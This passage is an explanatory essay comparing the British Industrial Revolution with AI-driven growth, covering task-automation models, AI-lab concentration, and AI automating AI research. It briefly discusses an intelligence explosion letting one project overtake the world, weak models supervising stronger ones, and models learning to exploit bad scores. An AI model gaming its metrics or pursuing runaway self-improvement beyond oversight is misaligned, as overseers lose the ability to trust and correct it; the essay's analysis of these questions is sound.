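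The computer figures come from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the most detailed attempt to measure how weak links have affected growth. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks essential to each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at various dates. The estimated automated share for American private business was 33 percent in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

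In this model, automating a task saves nothing at first, because a firm switches when people and machines cost the same. The savings come later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. At that rate, a task that costs the same either way today would cost about half as much with a machine as with a person after twenty years.

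They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two thirds would have limited output. Most of the gains from better machines came from using them for more tasks.

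The evidence that automation mattered a great deal is much better than the evidence for any exact share, including 87 percent. With an elasticity of 0.1 the figure falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that everything else made productivity fall. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between how fast machines and people improved almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti call their March 2026 draft preliminary. A summary of their work from a month earlier, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

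Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, with automation and new ideas each producing more of the other. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth stayed constant. In the simulation, whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

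If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

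Even the slower simulation eventually leads to very high growth. Its long-run growth rate is

population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly extra output leads, through research and automation, to still more output. With population growing 1 percent a year and their estimate of 0.95 for Φ, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, although the economy would take a very long time to get there. With a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above there would be no limit. A small error in the historical estimates could therefore change the distant forecast completely. The forecast for the next few decades depends more on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

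The model also implies that automating more tasks lowers the labor share, while cheaper machines for tasks that are already automated raise it, because firms then spend a smaller part of their money on machines. Nearly all income eventually goes to workers if some essential tasks always need people, but all of it goes to the owners of capital if machines can do everything. The recent fall in the American labor share would fit a period in which the effect of automating more tasks is the larger one, but weaker bargaining power could also explain it.

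### The pace of automation

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute the assumption that AI will automate tasks at close to the historical pace. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor responds to a later draft, in which the elasticity between tasks was 0.2 and growth reached 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what AI systems that can learn many kinds of task will do. The blogger predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and argues that the elasticity will matter little once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labor.

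In 2023 people still did 19 percent of the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's data, and how long they keep doing them depends on the pace of automation. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the average since 1950, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year, close to the rate in the computer industry, it would take 72 years, and at 20 percent only 13. Automation speeds up over time in the simulations, but no rate in the historical data is close to 20 percent a year.

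The critic's case for such a pace is much stronger for office work than for physical work. The critic relies partly on measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, made by METR, an organization that tests these systems, and assumes that physical skills will improve in the same way. In September, Figure's robots still failed at almost half of their household tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night. Robots would have to improve very fast to do these by 2030.

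Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises several objections to an earlier draft, which forecast that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. One is that new ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas real inventors concentrate on bottlenecks because removing them is most profitable. For example, once spinning was cheap, weaving became the scarce and expensive step, and Horrocks found a way to mechanize it. But power looms took decades more to displace most handloom weavers. AI companies can spread a new skill much faster, but only when it needs no new machines.

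Coey also argues that the model leaves out the possibility that AI could improve itself, and he suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Jones and Tonetti already let machines take over human tasks, so digital workers would change their results mainly if AI learned new tasks faster than machines have in the past. The results would then again depend mostly on the assumed pace of automation.

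More broadly, he objects to using relationships estimated from the past. AI could make research more productive, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier findings, and the past few years may be better evidence about this than the previous forty. The same doubt applies to the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital, which found values from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat those values as upper limits because firms in the studies could also automate more tasks. If AI helped firms redesign their work to need fewer of the scarce tasks, the elasticity could rise above any value in the historical record. In the table above, unlimited work on computers raises output by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triples it at 0.75.

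The critics have good reasons to doubt that automation will continue at 2 percent a year, but they haven't shown that the last tasks will be automated quickly. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes to a model is much easier than building a better one. Jones and Tonetti see their two simulations as extremes and expect the real path to be a mix of them. That would mean growth well above today's within a few decades, but not explosive growth in the next few years.

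If AI and robots can do new tasks as readily as old ones, this difference from the Industrial Revolution favors a faster transition and much higher growth than Britain had. The evidence that they can is moderate for office work and weak for physical work. Until machines can do nearly all of both, the tasks left to people will keep growth from rising as fast as AI improves.

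## Thousands of British mechanics and a few AI laboratories

How soon machines take over new tasks depends partly on who is trying to improve the machines. In industrial Britain, thousands of mechanics, engineers and factory owners worked on improvements, each in a small part of the economy. Today a handful of frontier laboratories train the most capable AI models, and businesses in much of the rest of the economy wait for their next release.

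### The Cornish pumping engine

Cornwall, in the far southwest of England, had rich copper and tin mines that kept flooding, and the coal for its pumps came by sea from Wales. Mine owners therefore cared a great deal about an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. An improved Newcomen engine reached a duty of 9.45 million in 1772 (Nuvolari 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). Watt's engine reached 18 million at first and 26 million after he refined it.

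Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a royalty equal to one third of the value of the fuel it saved. If a Newcomen engine would have burned 2,500 bushels of coal and Watt's burned 1,000, the mine saved 1,500 bushels and paid the partners the price of 500. Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, covered every engine with a separate condenser, and the partners refused to license it. When the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, they obstructed his attempts to improve it. Some mines installed pirate engines, but in 1799 the courts upheld the patent.

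For a decade after the patent ended, mine owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811, a group of mine managers began a monthly report on the engines at work in the county. Joel Lean, a respected manager, recorded each engine's design, load, coal use and duty, so anyone could see whose engine did best. The figures below come from a summary that his family published in 1839.

| Year | Engines reported | Average duty, millions | Best engine, millions |
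|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 29 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| 1820 | 46 | 28.7 | 41.3 |
| 1826 | 51 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| 1828 | 57 | 37.1 | 76.8 |
| 1838 | 61 | 48.7 | 84.2 |

Average duty rose 3.7 percent a year for 25 years. Nuvolari credits the sharing of information, but high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time, and the two effects can't be distinguished in the figures. Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type around 1812. He did not patent it and let others copy it. An older engine, built by Boulton and Watt at the Stray Park mine, offers a cleaner test. Its duty doubled from 16 to 32 million within three years of its first report. Some of that gain probably came from correcting neglect, since a well-kept Watt engine could reach 26 million.

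Cornish mine owners and engineers had unusual reasons to share their results. Investors typically held stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the county. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good entry in the reports won an engineer more work. Nobody had a theory that could predict which design would work, so engineers needed one another's results. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, a figure the average Cornish engine had already passed.

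Resentment of Watt's patent helped too. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari found that Cornish engineers took out 9.4 percent of Britain's steam patents before 1813, but only 0.9 percent from 1813 to 1852, when they were building the best engines in the country. Arthur Woolf tried to charge royalties for a patented engine, as Watt had done, but most mines waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He didn't patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

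The openness helped the rest of Britain much less. Engineers in Lancashire dismissed the Cornish figures as exaggerations and kept to Watt's low-pressure design for decades. Several people proposed similar reports for the textile districts, but the proposals failed. Coal was cheap there, so mill owners had less reason to care how other people's engines performed.

### Who improved the machines

British inventors commonly shared what they knew, and Cornwall was an extreme case. The historian Anton Howes collected the life histories of 677 people who improved some technology in Britain between 1651 and 1851. *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851*, a post on his blog Capitalism's Cradle, reports that nearly all of them began to innovate after meeting an inventor. Over 80 percent tried to spread innovation by publishing, lecturing, funding others or giving advice. Only about 40 percent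 held patents, and those who did rarely sued. According to the podcast Economics Detective (2017), Howes later extended the collection to more than 1,000 people, many of whom invented things outside their own trade.

These figures probably overstate how open inventors were, because people who published and lectured left more records than people who kept quiet. An inventor could also lecture on the value of improvement without telling competitors how his furnace worked. *Secrets for Sale?* finds that secrecy was common and effective in the Staffordshire pottery district. Howes acknowledges that he can't show why Britain was unusual without comparing its inventors with those of other countries.

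Most of the people who made new machines work were not famous. Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr studied 759 British mechanics and engineers. They distinguish the few major inventors from "tweakers", who improved inventions, and "implementers", who built and installed them. Most of the sample had learned through apprenticeship, and over 40 percent never took out a patent.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) tests whether such people mattered by comparing the 41 counties of England. It uses the 1851 census to count mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over by county of birth, since most of these men had started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. That count, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain 70 percent of the variation in how many men worked in textiles by 1831. Other things equal, a county with 10 percent more of these craftsmen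 had about 21 percent more textile employment, and one with 10 percent higher wages had about 44 percent less. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explain almost nothing.

Forty-one counties are a small sample. Because cotton mills also attracted mechanics, Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century price of a watchmaking apprenticeship to predict where skill would be plentiful, and got the same result. Their finding on wages seems to conflict with Allen's argument that expensive weavers made the power loom worth using. Both can be true if a trade mechanized when its own workers became scarce, but owners built the new mills where labor in general was cheap.

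Watchmakers mattered because spinning machines needed precise rollers and gears. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton mills had hired away so many of London's clock and instrument makers that ordinary business suffered. "Clockmaker's work" made up £950 of the £2,950 for which one mill was insured in 1799. The economist W. Walker Hanlon traces the rise of professional engineers and shows that invention became more specialized over the period. But these engineers worked for many clients, and no firm employed more than a small fraction of them.

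### Why growth was smooth

When many people make small improvements independently, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 workshops each have an even chance every year of finding an improvement that, once others copy it, raises the whole trade's output by 0.06 percent. Output grows 3 percent a year on average, and in about nineteen years out of twenty it grows between 2.4 and 3.6 percent. If a single laboratory instead has an even chance each year of finding one improvement worth 6 percent, average growth is still 3 percent, but in any given year output grows either 6 percent or not at all.

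The cancelling only works if the workshops succeed or fail separately. In this example, the typical deviation from average growth, in percentage points, is

3 × √(1/100 + 99/100 × correlation)

where the correlation measures how far the workshops' results move together. With no correlation the deviation is 0.3 points. With a correlation of just 0.25 it is 1.5 points, half as large as with a single laboratory. A hundred firms that all build on the same AI model are in this position, because a better model helps all of them and a faulty one hurts all of them.

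Slow copying smoothed growth further. Between 1826 and 1828 the best duty in Cornwall rose 70 percent after the engineer Samuel Grose began insulating his engines against heat loss. The average rose only 22 percent, because other mines had to alter or replace their engines first. Cornish pumps were also a tiny part of the British economy, so even the best engine's improvement would not have been noticeable in national output.

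Some improvements were large, though. Watt's engine multiplied the duty of the improved Newcomen engine by 2.75, slightly more than the average engine gained over 25 years of monthly reports. A mixture of a few large inventions and many small ones fits the history of steam better than either alone.

### Three companies at the front

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

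Cost limits how many laboratories can train the largest AI models. In 1830 a 30-horsepower steam engine cost about £1,800, which a single mill owner could afford. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

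Following the leading AI laboratories is much cheaper than leading. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in its 2024 technical report, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind, o1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and o1 scored 79.2 percent. DeepSeek also published its training method and R1's weights, making R1 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

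The leading laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Withholding such details has since become normal. Laboratories also use some models internally without releasing them. One such model, at Anthropic, produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's October 2026 paper, which refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science.

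Lean's reports showed how well each engine performed and how it was built. Public test scores show only which AI model performs best, and a competitor can't look up how its makers built it. Some of that knowledge spreads anyway, when researchers change jobs or when a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

Much of the work of making AI useful is still spread across many organizations. Software firms, hospitals and banks connect models to their own records, write instructions for them and check the results, much as Cornish engineers fitted a common design to each mine. Many can also change suppliers. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, has offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since 2024. But Cornish engineers also opened up Watt's engine and rebuilt it, which a firm can do with an open-weight model but not with a closed model that it rents.

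### Large bets and single decisions

A large company can afford experiments that a small one cannot. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and would raise the value of a product by 1 percent a year. For a firm with $20 billion in annual sales, that is worth $200 million in the first year. Each of 200 firms with $100 million in sales would gain only $1 million, so none of them would pay for the experiment alone, although together they would gain just as much. Cornish investors partly solved this problem by owning shares in many mines. A frontier laboratory solves it by selling one model to millions of customers. It also doesn't have to persuade sceptical engineers at other firms to adopt the result, as Cornish engineers had to in Lancashire.

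Concentrating AI development in a few laboratories makes large advances more likely and spreads them faster. It also makes growth less steady, since many users get the same improvement on the same day. Rival laboratories that keep their methods secret waste some of their money repeating one another's failed experiments.

Concentration also narrows the search for better designs. In Cornwall one design became standard, but Woolf and others kept building two-cylinder engines, and Nuvolari thinks this variety helped engineers avoid getting stuck with a design that small changes could no longer improve. Three laboratories that hire from the same pool of researchers and watch the same test scores may try fewer different approaches than several hundred workshops would. But one laboratory can run thousands of experiments a year, so counting organizations understates how many ideas they try. The greater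 danger is that all of them neglect an approach that scores poorly on current tests.

Boulton and Watt had enough control to hold back steam technology for years, and Nuvolari considers their patent highly damaging to innovation. But they had to take owners of pirate engines to court, and the engines could keep pumping during the case. Stopping a centrally hosted AI model is much easier. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaims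 one.

Nineteen days is a short interruption, and customers could turn to other companies' models. The loss would be greater in an economy that relied more on AI. If AI did a tenth of all work and one laboratory supplied half of it, losing that laboratory's models for 19 days would reduce a year's output by about 0.26 percent, even if no other work depended on them. If other work did depend on them, the loss would be larger. Open-weight models offer some protection because no government can recall every copy, but for the same reason a dangerous model can't be withdrawn.

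### Could one project outrun everyone else?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about how far concentration could go. They disagreed about "foom", an intelligence explosion inside a single AI project that would let that project overtake the rest of the world. They debated again in person in 2011, and MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later published the exchange as a book.

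Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which says it has found a set of tools that improve one another and asks investors to fund it in private until it can dominate many industries. He thought investors should be doubtful because real tools improve through contributions from many firms, and a company that cuts itself off loses those contributions. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group pioneered the mouse, but it never outgrew the rest of the computer industry.

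Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign itself would differ from any earlier tool. For centuries, people had used better tools to make better tools, but the human brain that designed them had stayed the same. If an AI could improve its own ability to design, each gain would make the next one easier, and a few key insights might be enough to start the process. A project that reached this point slightly before its rivals could then gain a large lead over them.

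Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how large individual advances are and how easily others can copy them. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's side with the Industrial Revolution, in which one invention led to another over decades, with no single moment when industrialization happened. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats that a sudden local takeover is unlikely because innovation is rarely that "lumpy". In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he writes that he could change his mind if there were two big jumps in a row, or if citations in AI research were unusually concentrated on a few papers.

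No laboratory left the others behind in 2025 or 2026, which supports Hanson on rivalry. DeepSeek's R1 matched a new kind of model within months of its release. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, the best models scored under 1 percent when the test launched in March 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard version and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent. An advance that large in eight months is lumpy, but two companies made it at almost the same time.

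Yudkowsky's predictions about the nature of AI have been more accurate than Hanson's. Hanson expected capable AI to grow out of many separate tools, but general models have replaced many specialized programs. His prediction about timing looks even worse. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning.

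The record can't show what would happen if AI took over most AI research. Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead and the capability of AI, on some measure, doubles every year. The leader's AI is then 19 percent more capable than its nearest rival's. If capability began to double every month, the same three months would make it eight times as capable. To stay as close as before, rivals would have to copy advances twelve times as fast. They might manage this if AI helped them copy too, but secrecy would matter more than it does now. Public rankings already leave out whatever the laboratories keep for internal use.

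Even a laboratory with an eightfold lead would need chips, electricity and customers from the rest of the economy, much as Boulton and Watt depended on the mines to build most of each engine. One project is therefore unlikely to outgrow the world economy quickly, though it could still gain a dangerous advantage in something that requires mainly software, such as breaking into computer systems.

There is fairly good evidence that the concentration of AI development in a few laboratories favors a more abrupt transition than Britain's. It probably also favors a faster one, but only weakly, because the companies and governments that can speed up those laboratories can also stop them.

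## Machine tools, human inventors and AI that does AI research

British engineers used machines to make better machines long before AI companies used AI to improve AI. Watt's engine needed a piston that fitted closely along the whole length of its cylinder. When he patented his condenser in 1769, no workshop could make such a cylinder, and steam leaked past the piston of his trial engine. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a mill that bored cylinders with a stiff bar held at both ends, so the cutter could not wander as it moved through the iron. Boulton reported a year later that one of Wilkinson's cylinders, 50 inches across, was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling throughout. The mill made Watt's engine practical, and Wilkinson bought one of the first and used it to blow air into a furnace, which helped him make more iron.

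Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that could be used more directly to make better lathes. A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool. In Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe, a long master screw moved the tool along the metal at a steady rate, so the new screw copied the master's thread. A careful engineer could correct some of the master's errors while cutting, then install the better screw in the next lathe. If each round halved the error, seven rounds would leave less than 1 percent of the original error.

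But in every round someone had to measure the new screw, work out where the remaining errors came from and decide what to change. Richard Roberts, James Nasmyth and Joseph Whitworth all worked for Maudslay before setting up on their own. Roberts built a machine for planing metal flat in 1817, Nasmyth designed a steam hammer in 1839, and Whitworth proposed a standard screw thread in 1841. Their tools were far more accurate than Wilkinson's, but no tool could design its successor, and the number of people who could design one grew only as fast as workshops trained them.

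AI research differs because its product can do research. How much this speeds up progress depends on how far the extra research offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The research loop as an equation

Economists use a simple equation for this kind of loop. For AI software, it is

growth rate of software = constant × effort^λ × software^−β

Software here means how much useful work AI gets out of a given set of chips, and effort means the amount of research. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve 52 percent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find. With β = 0.5, software that is twice as good improves 29 percent more slowly for the same effort.

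When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as employers can find and train researchers. The growth rate of software then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If effort grows 5 percent a year, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software improves 6 percent a year. Maudslay's trade worked roughly like this, with trained mechanics supplying the effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort is proportional to software. The growth rate is then proportional to software^(λ−β), and each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes one year.

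| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.857 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| Extra effort needed to keep growth constant through a doubling | 78% | 169% |
| Extra effort that AI supplies | 100% | 100% |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6 months | 5 years |
| Time for all ten | 7.5 years | 25 years |

The loop speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. In the table, r is 1.2 on the left and 0.7 on the right, so a fairly small difference in how quickly ideas run out determines whether progress accelerates or fades.

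### Estimates of the returns to research

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of r from other studies. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean for a self-feeding loop if λ were 0.6.

| Field | Estimated r | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | 1.40 |
| Software other than chess | about 1.3 | 1.10 |
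| The chess program Stockfish | 0.825 | 0.92 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Researchers estimate r by dividing the rate at which a technology improved by the rate at which research effort grew. The chip figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent, which gives an r of about 5. The same method gives a much lower figure for the whole economy, where a large increase in research has produced only modest growth in productivity.

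The two software estimates fall on either side of one, so past data do not settle whether an AI research loop would speed up. Both estimates also come from software that people improved, and AI researchers might make different mistakes or duplicate more of each other's work. Copies of a single model could all overlook the same idea, which would lower λ.

Davidson and colleagues built the estimates into a model of the whole economy. In their model,

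AI labor = software × number of chips × calculations per chip

Each part can grow. Research improves software and chip design, and investment buys more chips. AI labor then replaces people in some share of the tasks in four activities. After rounding, growth keeps accelerating if

0.5 × general research + production + software research + 5 × chip research > 1

where each name stands for the share of that activity's tasks that AI does. Automating all software research and nothing else brings the total to exactly one, the borderline. Automating a fifth of chip research does the same, because research on chips has paid off so well. If AI did the same share of tasks in all four activities, a share of 14 percent would be enough.

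The 14 percent threshold is surprisingly low and depends on generous assumptions. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of one, so more AI can always make up for a shortage of anything else. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 makes such substitution much harder. Davidson and colleagues say their model does not address bottlenecks, construction time or the quality of the estimates, among other things. An economy just above the threshold could still take generations to accelerate noticeably.

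They make the point themselves by asking why tractors did not cause a growth explosion, given that tractors led to more food, more people and eventually better tractors. One of their answers is that perhaps the economy was on a path to such an explosion, but a slow one. The model is most useful for locating the strong links in the loop, and it gives reason to watch chip design at least as closely as software.

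### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the company's October securities filing, Claude's share was over 90 percent in September, and code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

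Lines of code are easy to count, but they measure volume rather than productivity. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the later figure must too. In a March poll, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with the company's best model compared with having no AI. The median answer was four times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

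A second measure covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy graded the level of AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

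By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. Claude also did the grading, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss as a grading error. The index does not weight tasks by their importance to progress, so the 74 percent that people still led could include most of the decisions about what to try.

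Anthropic also tested how well Claude handles parts of the research process. In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task was well defined and scored automatically.

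In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for a way to let a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, though, and the method did not work as well on full-sized models.

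Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments at which someone working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51 percent of comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These scores suggest that Claude's judgment improved in those five months, but they don't show that it is better than people's, because the researchers deliberately picked human mistakes.

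### Twice as fast

The best outside estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

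The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the case on trust.

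The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, at a time when AI did little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around when laboratories began training reasoning models. If much of the 2026 acceleration has a similar cause, it could be a one-time increase in speed.

Doubling AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that more training compute supplies 40 percent of ordinary progress and better methods supply 60 percent. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to supply 160 percent of the old total to double progress, or 2.7 times as much as before. But researchers also need compute to test their methods. If their work and their experiments count equally, 2.7 times the progress on methods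 takes about 2.7², or seven, times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Other estimates of the gain needed to double progress differ widely, and a larger required gain means a weaker feedback loop. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain would double progress, and disputes an earlier Anthropic estimate that implied roughly fortyfold. They disagree largely about how much experiments hold researchers back.

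### A proof about points on a plane

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four others at that distance. Counting four pairs for each point counts every pair twice, so there are about 2n pairs.

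A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. With spacing 1/5, one unit is five grid steps, and each point has twelve partners. Four lie along the rows and columns, and eight lie three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That makes about 6n pairs. With spacing 1/65, each point has 36 partners, for about 18n pairs.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could produce many more pairs than such grids. Specifically, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n^1.01 once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

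This problem had stood for 80 years, but people had already posed it, and there was a clear test for a correct answer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to, whereas a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model better. Trying thousands of variations and keeping the ones that work would therefore be useful in AI research, even if it made for dull mathematics.

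A reader of Patel's essay, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a good score first, and that models learn to exploit bad ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. A study he commissioned of AI training from 2019 to 2026 found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did, and that the data improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI could plausibly do both. Patel's answer works well for the first stage of training, where predicting text is the goal itself, but less well for skills such as managing a project, where success may take months to judge.

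### Where automated research slows down

Experiments need chips, and a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still have a limited number of chips. Suppose effort in the equation depends equally on research work and experiments, so that effort = work^0.5 × experiments^0.5, with λ still at 0.6 and β at 0.5. If software and research work double while the number of experiments stays fixed, the growth rate falls by 13 percent instead of rising by 7 percent.

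Davidson and colleagues point to an offsetting effect. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which would restore the 7 percent rise. If it allowed only 41 percent more experiments, growth would fall by 3 percent. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two. Small experiments need less computing power, but researchers have to repeat some of them at full size, as Anthropic's agents found when their supervision method worked less well on larger models. And if a laboratory uses better algorithms to train bigger models, each full-sized test takes as much computing power as before.

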